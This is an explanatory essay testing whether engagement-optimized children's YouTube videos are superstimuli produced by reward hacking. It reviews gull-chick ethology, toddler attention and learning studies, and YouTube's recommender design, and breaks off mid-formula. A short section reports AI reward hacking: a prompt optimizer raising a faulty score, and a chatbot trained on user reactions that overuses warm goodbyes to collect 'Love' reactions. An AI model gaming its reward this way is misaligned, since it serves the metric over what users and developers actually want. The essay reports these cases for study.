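# Engagement optimization in children's video as a test case for superstimuli and reward hacking

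## Superstimuli, reward hacking and the claim about children's videos

Engagement optimization is the practice of selecting media by how much attention they hold. Video platforms do this on a very large scale. YouTube measures *watch time*, the minutes a viewer spends on a video or in a session, and its *recommender*, the software that chooses which videos to offer or play next, learns from this data. Producers earn advertising money from views, so they make more of whatever has done well. This creates a *closed loop*, in which responses to past videos determine which videos the platform shows and which ones producers make next. Many viewers of children's videos are too young to read. Some writers on technology and AI see these videos as an early, real instance of a problem they expect from machine learning systems, in which optimizing a measurable score raises it in ways nobody wanted.

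The Finger Family videos are one example. In each video, the fingers of a hand have the faces of a family, superheroes or farm animals, and take turns singing a short song. The artist and writer James Bridle traced the format to a 2007 video with 200,000 views, according to a transcript of his talk on Digitalcast. In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, Bridle (2017) put the number of versions on YouTube at 17 million or more, with billions of views between them, but warned that bots had made and watched many of them.

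The summary of Bridle's talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube* (2018) describes unknown people or groups who "hack the brains of young children in return for advertising revenue". A more careful version of the claim is that a loop which selected only for watching arrived at stimuli that hold children's attention without benefiting them, and that nobody had to intend or understand this. The claim combines the superstimulus, an idea from the study of animal behaviour, with reward hacking, an idea from AI research.

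### Gull chicks, painted rods and giant eggs

A *superstimulus* is a stimulus that triggers a response more strongly than the natural things the response is tuned to. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call it a "supernormal stimulus". Their standard example comes from Niko Tinbergen. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In work published in 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, to see how the pecking changed. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip, which hardly looked like a gull.

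Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tried the rod on incubator-hatched chicks of a closely related species, all less than two days old. She compared the rod with a flat card model of an adult head in profile three times, varying the other models the chicks saw.

| Other models in the test | Chicks | Pecks at the rod in 30 seconds | Pecks at the model head in 30 seconds |
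|---|---|---|---|
| A head seen from below | 31 | 21.7 | 17.1 |
| Heads with one feature of the rod added | 22 | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| Heads with three features of the rod added | 22 | 22.0 | 20.1 (no significant difference) |

The rod's score barely changes from row to row, while the ordinary head's score doubles. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks who repeatedly saw highly attractive models pecked harder at everything. So the rod does score higher than the head, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what else the chick has seen.

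Her other results complicate the usual description of a superstimulus as an enlarged version of something natural. Painting three white stripes on the bill of the model head raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1, whereas making the bill longer or thinner had almost no effect. No gull has white stripes like these on its bill, so the most powerful part of the rod was not an enlarged version of anything on the parent. Making a feature bigger also didn't always increase pecking. Rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick drew the most pecks, and the response had fallen off by 10 millimetres.

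It is still unclear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that it resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from underneath, but Ross-Smith's model of that view did no better than the profile. She leans towards the explanation that the rod resembles food, since young chicks eat reddish, segmented worms, but concedes that the preference may be an accident of the chick's nervous system. Learning can produce a similar effect, called peak shift. An animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most to a new stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one, but by more. The response to a superstimulus therefore need not be inborn, and calling something a superstimulus does not explain why it works.

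A different experiment in Tinbergen's gull work also needed correction. He had shown chicks model heads whose yellow bills carried patches of various colours, and textbooks cite the result as a preference for red. But in the data he published in 1948, a black patch drew more pecks. Tinbergen later blamed his procedure, because he had presented the red-patched model more often than the rest, and he adjusted the figures. The biologist Carel ten Cate compared the original data sheets, which had stayed in Leiden, with Tinbergen's later accounts and found large differences, according to Machteld (2013), a former student of his. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) then ran the experiment both ways in *Tinbergen revisited*. When they showed the red-patched model more often, red did not come first, because the chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most. When they showed every model equally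 often, red came first. Tinbergen had correctly guessed this result without running the experiment that way. The rod result is unaffected, but counting responses without counting presentations can mislead, and the same mistake is easy to make with view counts.

The other classic demonstrations used eggs. The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz worked with Tinbergen on greylag geese, which roll a stray egg back to the nest and will do the same with objects much larger than an egg. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took the method furthest. In the 1950s and 1960s he brought about two hundred decorated dummy eggs, as well as square and giant ones, to a gull colony on Terschelling and swapped them for real eggs. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, shape and size mattered to the gulls, but the pattern of dots hardly did and colour did not. The finding on colour seems to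 conflict with Ross-Smith's review, which lists herring gulls among the birds with supernormal preferences for certain egg sizes and colours.

### From birds to candy bars

The central observation of *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), by the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett, is that people build their own superstimuli, whereas animals seldom meet one unless an experimenter builds it. Barrett argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory evolved on the savannah and now misfire in response to sweet drinks, huge-eyed soft toys and reports of distant enemies.

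In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described how market incentives can produce superstimuli. Taste once guided people to nourishing food, but a candy bar contains more sugar, salt and fat than anything a hunter-gatherer could find. Its maker profits from making it tasty and has no equally strong incentive to make it healthy, because buyers cannot taste health. Competition strengthens the incentive. A video game slightly more absorbing than its rivals may take a large share of their customers, so every seller has a reason to make its product a little more absorbing, even past the point where it does harm. Yudkowsky saw one possible limit, since players who lose their jobs stop paying subscriptions.

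Economists reply to this kind of argument that people who know their own weaknesses can stay away from the shop, or choose a workplace without a candy machine. That is a fair point about adults, but it is much weaker for a two-year-old, who relies on a parent to keep temptation away. Yudkowsky's brake is also weaker here, since advertisers pay for most of what small children watch.

The analogy with gulls may have limits. Ross-Smith could count gulls' pecks at a rod and at a head within the same half hour, whereas Barrett and Yudkowsky mostly reason from cases. The term "superstimulus" is also used more broadly outside ethology. *The age of superstimuli* (2018) applies it to any set of sensory inputs with a large effect on thought or behaviour, "usually" because they amplify something that people evolved to respond to. That definition might include a good novel. The narrower ethological meaning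 is more useful for judging videos because it requires a comparison with something ordinary.

### Scores and what they stand for

The remaining terms come from economics and AI research. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they want. For example, a platform uses minutes watched as a proxy for a child's enjoyment or benefit. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a school is judged on its exam results, it will drill its pupils for the exam, and the results will become a poorer guide to what the pupils know.

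*Machine Love* (2023) illustrates the process with a simulation in which an artificial agent starts in an environment that suits it well and an evolutionary search then alters that environment. When the search selects for the agent's flourishing, engagement also rises. When it selects for engagement, both rise for a while, but the search then settles on an environment full of places that attract the agent strongly and satisfy it little, and flourishing drops. This is *overoptimization*, pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stood for gets worse. The simulation allows attraction and satisfaction to diverge by design, so it can't show whether they diverge in children's video. It does show why an early correlation between watching and benefit is weak evidence that the two will stay correlated under heavy selection for watching.

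*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a proxy without achieving the goal it was meant to measure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives a clear example, in which software rewrote a language model's instructions to raise a faulty score. The score rose, but performance on the real goal generally fell. When a second model deleted the passages that spelled out the hacking, the score dropped and performance on the real goal recovered.

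The score that an optimizer raises often comes from people. A *human judge* is a person whose reactions or ratings supply that score, knowingly or not, such as a toddler who keeps watching. An *exploit* is a regular way of raising the score without serving the purpose behind it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" because users had tended to react that way to warm goodbyes. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

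Lastly, *blind optimization* means selecting by score without a model of why some options score higher. A platform optimizes blindly if it promotes whichever clip kept children watching longest without a model of why they kept watching.

Some AI safety writers already treat social media as an example of superstimuli and reward hacking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the endless feed to laboratory rats that chose an artificial reward over survival, and treats both as cases where optimization breaks the link between a proxy and what people care about. Whether children's videos are another example depends on facts about the videos.

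### Four tests

The claim about children's videos bundles together four statements, each of which could be true without the others.

1. Selection: a measured response, such as watch time, decided which videos spread and which ones producers copied.
2. Blindness: nobody designed the winning features from an understanding of why they work.
3. Strength: children respond to the videos more strongly than to ordinary material.
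4. Loss: the benefit that the response normally tracks is reduced or missing.

Strength, selection, blindness and loss need to be kept separate because familiar examples meet some of these conditions but not others. A candy bar meets the conditions of strength and loss but not blindness, because its makers know that sugar sells. Selection and loss are enough for reward hacking, even if the response is no stronger than usual. The full claim about children's videos requires all four.

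Popularity establishes selection, but not blindness, strength or loss. Pinkfong's "Baby Shark Dance" had 16.42 billion views when Muscat (2025), in *Why toddlers are now YouTube's real ad money makers*, reported that it had been YouTube's most-watched video for five years running. Even allowing for some bots, the video almost certainly did well on the measure that matters for selection. The view count is no evidence of blindness, since Pinkfong is a professional children's brand and may have known what it was doing. It doesn't establish strength because it mixes how readily children watch a video with how often the platform offers it. The same confusion spoiled Tinbergen's colour experiment, although there the extra showings lowered the red model's score, while on a platform they raise the view count. Repeated viewing doesn't establish loss either, since children ask for the same bedtime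 book night after night and few people would count that as a loss.

Evidence for blindness has to come from how people made the videos. The artist Kate Rhoades told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that she could not explain why her 46-second Finger Family clip had reached 3 million views. Her puzzlement supports the claim only modestly, because she had borrowed a format that was already popular, and other producers may have understood it better than she did.

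The strength of a supposed superstimulus has to be measured, because plausible candidates sometimes fail. Biologists have long cited the cuckoo chick's begging as a natural superstimulus for its foster parents. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a playback experiment on barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The calls did not make the parents bring more food, and males brought less. The choice of comparison also matters. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, found that chicks' begging varied strongly with the size of the spot even within the natural range. Holding children's attention better than a dull programme is therefore very weak evidence that a video is a superstimulus, and the video would have to be compared with good ordinary programmes and hold attention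 better than they do.

Loss is the hardest of the four to establish. A gull chick gets food by pecking at a parent's bill but not by pecking at a knitting needle painted red. Ross-Smith also cites evidence that the size and colour of the spot on the parent's bill reflect the parent's condition, so the chick is normally responding to an informative signal. A child's attention has no single benefit. Looking at a face, following a voice or watching something move may bring language, company, knowledge or a pleasant few minutes. To say that a video deprives a child of the benefit, one has to know which of these the child's attention would otherwise have brought.

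## What holds a young child's attention, and whether it teaches

The recommender and the producers judge a video by how much attention children give it. A platform that selects for watching would favor videos that teach or delight if small children looked only at those, but it would favor movement and flashes if children looked at anything that moved and flashed. Psychologists have studied what holds children's attention since the 1970s, mostly by sitting children in front of a television and recording when they look at it.

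Researchers record when a child looks at the screen, whereas a platform's watch time keeps adding up while the video plays, even if the child has turned away to play with blocks. Still, a parent will probably switch off a video that the child ignores, so it makes sense to start with what makes children look and keep looking.

### Movement, surprise and momentum

Some sights attract the eye regardless of what they mean. Shepherd and Kidd (2024), in *Visual engagement is not synonymous with learning in young children*, list the onset of motion, strong contrast and saturated colour. Videos add cuts, camera movements, sound effects and music. Researchers call these *formal features* because they are separate from a video's content. A director can film the same story with four cuts or forty, for example. Computers can measure some of these features. Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers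 Viewing Fantastical Cartoons*, calculated flicker, the change in each pixel's brightness from one frame to the next. *Salience* is the power to attract the eye through features like these.

Salient features such as cuts and noises probably matter most to the least experienced viewers. *Determining if two-year-olds prefer comprehensible television* (Frankenfield, 2004) summarizes an account by psychologists Wright, Huston and colleagues, in which a very young child turns to the screen because of a cut or a noise and only then starts to work out what is going on. With practice, children learn what these features signal, and they look up when they expect something they will understand and like. A one-year-old might therefore look up at a jingle just because it is a noise, while a four-year-old might look up because they have learned what usually follows it.

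More salience doesn't always produce more looking. According to *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, pictures with more edges, a rough measure of visual complexity, held older infants' attention for longer but made no difference for younger infants or toddlers. Ross-Smith's gull chicks likewise pecked less when the rod was too thick.

Predictability also affects attention. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to infants aged 7 and 8 months. They defined each event's complexity as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that an ideal learner, making the best possible use of everything shown so far, would have given the event. With base-2 logarithms, an event with a probability of 1/2 has a complexity of 1, and an event with a probability of 1/64 has a complexity of 6. Infants were most likely to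 look away when complexity was very low or very high. Kidd and her colleagues suggest that infants implicitly avoid spending effort on what they already know and on what they cannot learn. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports that older children also find information of medium complexity hardest to leave.

If that is right, attention is a fairly good guide to what a child can learn, but a poorer one to what is worth learning. A song that repeats one verse with a new animal each time keeps mildly surprising a child, but may teach nothing except which animal comes next.

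The longer a child has been looking at a video, the longer the look seems likely to continue, a pattern the psychologist Daniel Anderson and his colleagues called *attentional inertia*. If a child had the same chance *h* of looking away in every second, the share of looks that lasted at least *t* seconds would be about e^(−*ht*), and a look that had gone on for a minute would be as likely to end in the next second as a new one. Real looks fit a lognormal distribution better, in which the logarithm of a look's length follows a bell curve. Most looks end within seconds, but those that last become less and less likely to end in any given second.

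Richards and Cronise (2000), in *Extended Visual Fixation in the Early Preschool Years*, found this pattern in 40 children aged 6 to 24 months who watched at least 20 minutes of the *Sesame Street* film *Follow That Bird*. The children's hearts slowed over the course of a look, which is a sign of engaged attention in infants, and returned to their earlier rate just before the child looked away. Richards and Turner (2001), in *Extended Visual Fixation and Distractibility in Children*, tried to distract 40 children of the same ages from the film by showing a silent pattern or film clip for five seconds on a second screen to one side. The children turned to it on 624 of 1,077 usable occasions, and were less likely to turn the longer they had been looking at the film. This effect did not differ significantly between 6 and 24 months. Anderson, Choi and Lorch (1987) had similarly found that children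 aged 3 and 5 were harder to distract after 15 seconds of looking.

Differences between scenes could explain part of this. If some scenes are absorbing and others are boring, the looks that reach 20 seconds will mostly be at absorbing scenes, and they'll be hard to interrupt even if attention never deepens during a look. The heart rate results are better evidence that attention does deepen, because heart rate slows within a look.

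Inertia also occurs away from screens. Choi and Anderson found that 5-year-olds became harder to distract the longer they had been playing with toys, so inertia during a video is not evidence that the video is exploiting anything. But it does complicate using watch time as a score. Inertia can keep a viewer watching through a cut or a change of scene, and in adults even from a drama into the commercials. Some of the minutes that a platform credits to one video may therefore be due to whatever the child was watching before it.

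### Backward speech and scrambled scenes

If salience alone held children's attention, they would watch a programme for just as long when it made no sense. In 1981 Anderson, Lorch, Field and Sanders tested this on children aged 2, 3½ and 5, using segments of *Sesame Street*. They showed some segments normally and some in random order, and replaced the speech in others with Greek or backward speech. Backward speech is a good control because the pictures stay the same and the soundtrack stays about as loud and varied. Richards and Cronise report that the children watched the normal and reordered segments for about the same time, but watched those with Greek or backward speech for far less.

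Salience alone cannot easily explain that. Reordering the parts also did little damage, which suggests that the children needed to understand what people were saying at each moment more than they needed the parts to come in order.

Children can look at a screen without thinking about what is on it, so Lorch and Castle (1997), in *Preschool children's attention to television*, measured their mental engagement using reaction times. Thirty-five 5-year-olds watched a 35-minute *Sesame Street* programme and responded as fast as they could whenever they heard a signal. A slower response means that the programme was taking up more of the child's mental capacity. Responses were slower during segments with comprehensible speech, provided that the child was looking at the screen when the signal came. They slowed further when a look or a stretch of content had lasted for some time, but only in the normal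 segments. The deepening engagement thought to make up inertia therefore seems to depend on the programme making sense, both in its words and in the order of its scenes.

All of these children were at least 2, and the evidence for younger ones is thinner. In Richards and Cronise's experiment, the lengths of children's looks at the *Sesame Street* film and at computer-generated patterns with sounds followed much the same distribution at 6 and 12 months, but different distributions at 18 and 24 months. The comparison isn't a clean test of comprehension, since the film also contained faces and voices that the patterns lacked, and there were only ten children at each age. But other work also points to a change at about 18 months. Essex and colleagues cite evidence that children of about that age can tell a shuffled programme from an intact one, and *Meaningful Memory?* found that 18-month-olds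 remembered cartoons only if they had a meaningful storyline.

Salience alone may therefore explain much of what a baby watches, but not much of what a two-year-old watches. This weakens the comparison with gull chicks pecking at a rod. If two videos are equally bright and busy but one is gibberish, two-year-olds should on average spend less time watching the gibberish. A recommender that selects for watching should then favour the video that makes sense.

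The video that best holds children's attention doesn't necessarily do them any good. Children have to understand a video to learn from it, but understanding is not enough, since a child can understand every word of a song on the fiftieth hearing and learn nothing from it.

### More looking without more learning

Shepherd and Kidd tested whether young children learn more from material they look at more. They write that makers of children's media often assume so, and that some test how well their videos hold a toddler's gaze.

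Fifty-five children aged 3 to 6 completed the experiment, and 49 provided usable eye-tracking data. Each child learned invented names for six toy monsters. In twelve short trials, each monster appeared twice on a screen while a recorded voice named it. For 26 children, chosen at random, the monsters stood on a still grey background. For the other 23, the monsters stood in front of colourful, silent videos of natural scenes, with a new video each time. Parents wore blindfolds or closed their eyes, and listened to music, so they could not steer the child.

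Two tests followed. In the first, the screen showed two monsters, the voice named one, and an eye tracker recorded which one the child looked at longer. In the second, an experimenter put all six real toys on a table and asked the child to hand them over by name, one at a time. Guessing would give 50% on the first and about 17% on the second.

| | Grey background | Moving background | Difference |
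|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the screen while learning | 81.04% | 87.41% | p < 0.001 |
| Correct toy handed over | 53% | 47% | p = 0.44 |
| Longer look at the correct toy on screen | 72.39% | 71.64% | Not significant |

Shepherd and Kidd assigned the backgrounds at random, so their result shows that the moving background made children look more without helping them learn more. This is a small example of a proxy, looking time, failing to track its purpose, learning. A producer of vocabulary videos who was paid by looking time would choose the moving background.

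It is unclear whether the moving background did any harm. The gap between 53% and 47% is about a third of a toy out of six, and with p = 0.44 it could easily be chance. But the result doesn't rule out a modest harm, because 49 children are too few to detect one reliably.

Shepherd and Kidd also compared children within each group. With the grey background, children who had looked at the screen more tended to hand over more of the right toys, but with the moving background, those who had looked most did worst. The difference between these two relationships was significant after controlling for age (β = 1.823, p = 0.0017), but it appeared only in the test with real toys, not in the on-screen test.

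This is the most striking finding in the paper, but it is a correlation. The experiment assigned each child a background but did not control how long the child looked at it. Watching the moving scenes may have taken attention away from the names. But children who find it hard to look away from a moving scene may also be slower at learning words, or a tired child may stare at the screen without listening. In those cases, getting the child to look less would not improve the score. The eye tracking also gives little support to the attention explanation, since children who looked longer at the monster itself didn't learn more names in either group.

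In their discussion, Shepherd and Kidd write that increasing attention through salient features "resulted in worse learning outcomes", but the comparison that tests this shows no significant effect of the background. They later note that the two groups performed equally well. They also link their findings to the theory that overstimulating media damage development, which a single session of learning toy names can't show.

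*Passive and active screen time relate differently to attention in preschool children* describes a study that fits the more modest finding about formal features. Faster-paced television drew much more visual attention than slower-paced television, but comprehension did not differ significantly.

But looking and learning sometimes go together. In *Attention to text in video predicts young children's orthographic knowledge*, the children who looked more at the written words in a video knew more about how words are written. This may be because learning depends on where in the picture a child looks. Looking longer at a word might help a child recognize it, while looking longer at a waterfall behind a toy doesn't help the child learn the toy's name. The explanation could also run the other way, since children who already know some letters look at letters more. A good producer can direct children's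 attention by putting the movement and noise where the lesson is. *Visual motherese?* compares designing television for toddlers to the way a caregiver shapes speech so that a small child can follow it. A score based on minutes watched doesn't show whether the movement and noise draw attention to the lesson or away from it.

Infants and young children find it hard to apply what they have seen on a screen to real life, even when the video is well made. Psychologists call this the *video deficit*. Frankenfield describes a 1977 experiment by McCall, Parke and Kavanaugh in which children between 18 months and 3 years copied a series of actions less well after seeing it on videotape than after seeing a person do it in front of them. A toddler therefore probably loses more when an hour of video replaces an hour with a talkative grandparent than when it replaces another programme.

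### Fast cartoons and impossible events

Researchers have also studied whether certain videos temporarily impair children's *executive function*, the mental skills needed to keep a goal in mind, resist an impulse and switch between rules.

In the best-known experiment, by Lillard and Peterson (2011), sixty 4-year-olds spent nine minutes watching *SpongeBob SquarePants* (a fast cartoon), watching *Caillou* (a slow one), or drawing. Afterwards they did tasks such as repeating numbers backwards, moving the discs of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and waiting for a reward. The children who had watched *SpongeBob* did worse than both other groups, according to Namazi and Sadeghi's review of fifteen papers, *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (2024). The experiment could not separate the effect of pace from that of fantasy, because *SpongeBob* is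 also full of impossible events, while *Caillou* is about the everyday life of a small boy.

Lillard, Drell and colleagues (2015), in *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function*, followed it up with three experiments. The first involved 160 children aged 4 and 6, who did worse after either of two fast, fantastical cartoons than after playing with toys or watching a slow, realistic show. In the second, with sixty 4-year-olds, a fast and fantastical educational programme lowered scores as much as *SpongeBob* did, compared with reading a book of the same story. An educational purpose was evidently no protection. The third experiment varied pace and fantasy separately. Two other teams later did the same, and Namazi and Sadeghi report all three results:

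| Children | What they watched | Effect of faster pace on executive function | Effect of fantasy on executive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 aged 4 | Four television programmes, 8 to 9 minutes | None found | Worse |
| 187 aged 3½ to 5 | Narrated stories filmed for the experiment, 5 to 6 minutes | None found | Better |
| 218 aged 4 to 7 | Four cartoons, 11 minutes | None found | Worse |

So the experiments best suited to testing the popular explanation, that rapid cutting exhausts small children, don't support it. Other evidence on pace is mixed. Sanketh and colleagues found that 279 children aged 4 to 6 were slower at puzzles and sorting tasks after *Tom and Jerry* than after the gentler *Barney*, but again the two shows differ in much more than speed. Studies also label shows as fast or slow inconsistently. *Tom and Jerry* was the fast cartoon in that experiment but one of the slow ones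 in the experiment with 218 children, reported in *Do Animations Impair Executive Function in Young Children?* (Fan and colleagues, 2022).

Pace may have narrower effects. In one experiment, 2- to 4-year-olds watched a film of a narrator reading a story, in versions that differed only in the number of edits. Those who saw the faster version switched between toys more often afterwards. Anderson and colleagues found no such effect in the 1970s, when they showed 4-year-olds 40 minutes of *Sesame Street* in a fast or a slow edit. Their fast edit was slow by current standards, so the result may not apply to what children watch today.

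The effect of fantasy has held up better, but not in every study. Rhodes and colleagues (2019), in *Immediate impact of fantastical television content on children's executive functions*, tested 80 children aged 5 and 6 before and after viewing, which Lillard's team had mostly not done. They found lower scores after a fantastical cartoon on inhibition, memory and flexibility, but not on planning. Li, Hsueh and colleagues (2020), in *Viewing Fantastical Events in Animated Television Shows*, found a drop in executive function among 90 Chinese preschoolers. But an experiment with 32 children found no effect on flexibility, and *Is watching television really detrimental to the executive functions of young children?* reports none on attention or inhibition among 65 children aged 5 to 7. A test of three levels of fantasy found the worst performance at the middle level, which conflicts with any theory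 in which more fantasy means more strain.

*Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Hinten, Scarf and Imuta pooled the experiments. Pace had no significant overall effect across 19 studies and 1,431 children, but fantasy had a significant negative effect across 16 studies and 1,297 children. Hinten told Dolan that the difference was "not especially large" and that results varied greatly between studies. She also warned against concluding that *SpongeBob*, or fantasy in general, is bad for children.

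The effects of fantasy and salience can also be hard to separate. In earlier work, Essex and colleagues measured the programmes from Lillard's experiments and found that the ones with bad effects also had more flicker and edges. So for their 2025 experiment, they took pairs of clips from the same *Looney Tunes* episodes, one with an impossible event and one without, and matched each pair for length, characters, cuts and flicker. In one of the fantastical clips, Daffy Duck multiplies himself to perform a dance routine.

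Thirty-six toddlers aged 18 months came to the laboratory twice and saw one set of clips on each visit, about seven minutes in all. Before the first clips and after each round, they did a simple eye-movement task. A black dot flashed on one side of a screen, and a second later a target appeared on the other side. The target turned into an animated animal when the child looked at it. Over repeated trials, toddlers learn to ignore the dot and look ahead to where the animal will be. By the final round, the share of trials on which they did this had risen by 45 percentage points with the ordinary clips and by 28 points with the fantastical ones (p = 0.04).

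The result is fragile. The difference across all rounds combined was not significant (p = 0.09), and only about 25 children contributed data to the final round of each visit. But the experiment offers evidence about the mechanism. In *Television and Children's Executive Function*, Lillard, Li and Boguszewski had proposed that fantastical events might wear children out by constantly redirecting their attention. Li and colleagues seemed to confirm this when they recorded more and shorter fixations during a fantastical cartoon. When salience was matched, Essex and colleagues found no difference in fixation length. They think the toddlers may instead have had trouble making sense of what they saw.

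So a brief dip in executive function is a drawback, but it isn't evidence that the child's attention was wasted. Effort can tire a child whether or not it is worthwhile, and a child might also do worse on a self-control task straight after a difficult puzzle or a strange and wonderful story.

These experiments also don't fully test the claim about superstimuli, because the experimenters decided what each child watched and for how long. They measured how children performed afterwards, not which cartoon they would have kept watching. Faster pacing can make children look more, but it doesn't reliably impair their performance overall. Fantasy impairs performance modestly, but these experiments don't show that it keeps children watching. Shepherd and Kidd's moving background comes closest to an exploit because it increased looking with no measurable gain, and it was neither fast-cut nor fantastical.

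### Short clips and long habits

The experiments on pace and fantasy tested children within minutes of viewing. Researchers generally expect the effects to be brief, and nobody has shown that they build up over months of watching. The evidence for lasting harm is mostly associations, which are difficult to interpret at this age. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children* reviews research on children aged 2 to 5 and finds that those with more screen time commonly have more trouble with attention and self-control. According to the review, these difficulties could instead lead to more screen time, because parents may give a restless child a screen to calm them down.

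The meta-analysis in *Exposure to interactive media, but at low levels* combined 30 studies with 7,740 children up to age 6 and found no significant overall relation between media exposure and executive function. The relation varied with the kind and amount of media. Total minutes, which is roughly what a platform records, may be too coarse a measure to predict much about a child.

Short-form video, the brief clips on services such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts, has attracted the most recent concern. In *How the attention economy impacts young children*, the US early-childhood organisation Zero to Three calls short-form videos and AI-generated "slop" the "prime offenders of the attention economy". A new clip every few seconds brings frequent changes and surprises, and a child who loses interest in one clip only has to wait for the next.

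But the studies are mostly about older children. Chiencharoenthanakij, Yothamart and colleagues (2025), in *Short‐Form Video Media Use Is Associated With Greater Inattentive Symptoms*, surveyed the guardians of school-age children at a hospital in Thailand and found more symptoms of inattention among children who used more short-form video. *Short-form video consumption in primary school children* looks for similar associations among 376 pupils in Bern. Neither study assigned children to watch short videos, so the link could exist because the clips make children inattentive or because inattentive children like short clips. There is even less work on younger children. Sapriyanti, Fitri and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Parental Mediation on Children's Sustained Attention*, write that people assume fast-paced clips influence young children's abilities.

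None of these studies randomly assigned under-fives to short clips or longer videos and compared the results, so whether short clips harm this age group remains untested. The older experiments are only a rough substitute. Lillard's 4-year-olds watched one whole cartoon with a plot and familiar characters. A stream of unrelated clips might be harder for a small child to follow, or it might have less effect because each clip takes so little effort to watch. The Digital Wellness Lab, which studies children's use of media, notes that much of the research on pace concerns television, although young children now often watch YouTube. It cites one analysis in which only 27% of the videos that young children watched were slow-paced, and another in which 39.1% contained attention-grabbing features.

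Hinten is preparing a study that may provide some evidence on longer exposure. It uses data from Growing Up in New Zealand, a long-running study that follows children, to test whether repeated viewing of particular programmes in toddlerhood predicts executive function later in childhood. Like the surveys, it will have to deal with the fact that the toddlers and their parents chose the programmes themselves.

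## How recommendation and imitation select children's videos

In the laboratory, an experimenter chose what each child watched, but on YouTube, what a child sees next depends on what earlier viewers watched and what producers made in response. According to a figure cited in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (2026), 70% of YouTube views come from recommendations.

In 2017, Nextgov's *The Algorithm That Makes Preschoolers Obsessed With YouTube* described this loop. One trip round it for a new Finger Family video looks like this:

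1. Impression: the platform shows a child the video's thumbnail, the small still image that advertises it.
2. Click: the child or a parent taps the thumbnail, or autoplay starts the video without a tap.
3. Watch time: the platform records how many minutes the video plays before someone stops it.
4. Model update: the recommender adjusts its predictions to fit the new record.
5. Ranking: the video moves up or down the list of suggestions for other viewers.
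6. View count: a higher place brings more views, and the total appears in public.
7. Advertising revenue: YouTube pays the producer a share of the income from ads, if the channel is big enough to qualify.
8. Imitation: other producers notice the view count and copy the format.
9. New upload: the copies go online, and the platform starts showing their thumbnails.

The recommender and the producers who imitate popular videos rely on different data. The recommender can learn from minutes watched, but producers cannot see that figure for their rivals' videos and have to go by views and likes. Since bots inflate some view counts, producers may sometimes copy a format that few children watched. The recommender can also update within a day, while a new video may take a week to make.

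### What the recommender learns from

Most of what outsiders know about YouTube's recommender comes from papers its engineers published between 2016 and 2019. YouTube has changed the system since then, so the papers describe an earlier version.

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system in which one model picked candidates from the whole catalogue and another ranked them. The ranking model predicted how many minutes of watching would result from showing a video, rather than the chance of a click. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the engineers preferred watch time because ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish.

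They made this prediction with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event, but weighted each click by the minutes watched. Suppose the platform shows a video *N* times, viewers click *k* times, and the *i*th click leads to *T*ᵢ minutes of watching. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click as *k*/(*N* − *k*). With the weights, the estimate becomes Σ*T*ᵢ/(*N* − *k*). Most showings don't lead to a click, so *N* − *k* is nearly *N*, and this estimate is close to the average number of minutes watched per showing.

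For example, a thumbnail that gets 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions, with four minutes of watching after each click, scores 200/950, or about 0.21. A misleading thumbnail that gets 100 clicks from 1,000 impressions, with only one minute of watching after each, scores 100/900, or about 0.11, so it ranks lower despite getting twice as many clicks.

Watch time therefore fixed a problem with an earlier proxy that producers had learned to exploit, but it had its own weaknesses. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) points out that the 2016 design assumes a viewer's interest rises linearly with minutes watched, and describes a later method that compares videos only with others of similar length. Without such a correction, an hour-long compilation of nursery rhymes can collect far more minutes than a three-minute song, even if children like the song better. Bridle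 found that compilations of an hour or more were a common tactic on children's channels in 2017.

The next published design, described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018), also gave a video credit for the viewing that followed it. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions to take. Here, an action is a recommendation, which the software chooses based on what the viewer has done so far. A recommended video that nobody clicks gets no reward. If someone clicks it, the software adds up rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. A cartoon that leads to two more hours of viewing can therefore get a larger reward than one after which the child goes off to play, even if the child watched both to the end.

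Chen and colleagues also had to deal with the fact that a recommender learns from its own past choices. Let *β*ᵢ be the share of recommendations that earlier versions gave to video *i*, and *r*ᵢ the reward that the video earns when the platform shows it. In a simplified setting, software that ignores its own influence ends up recommending the video with probability

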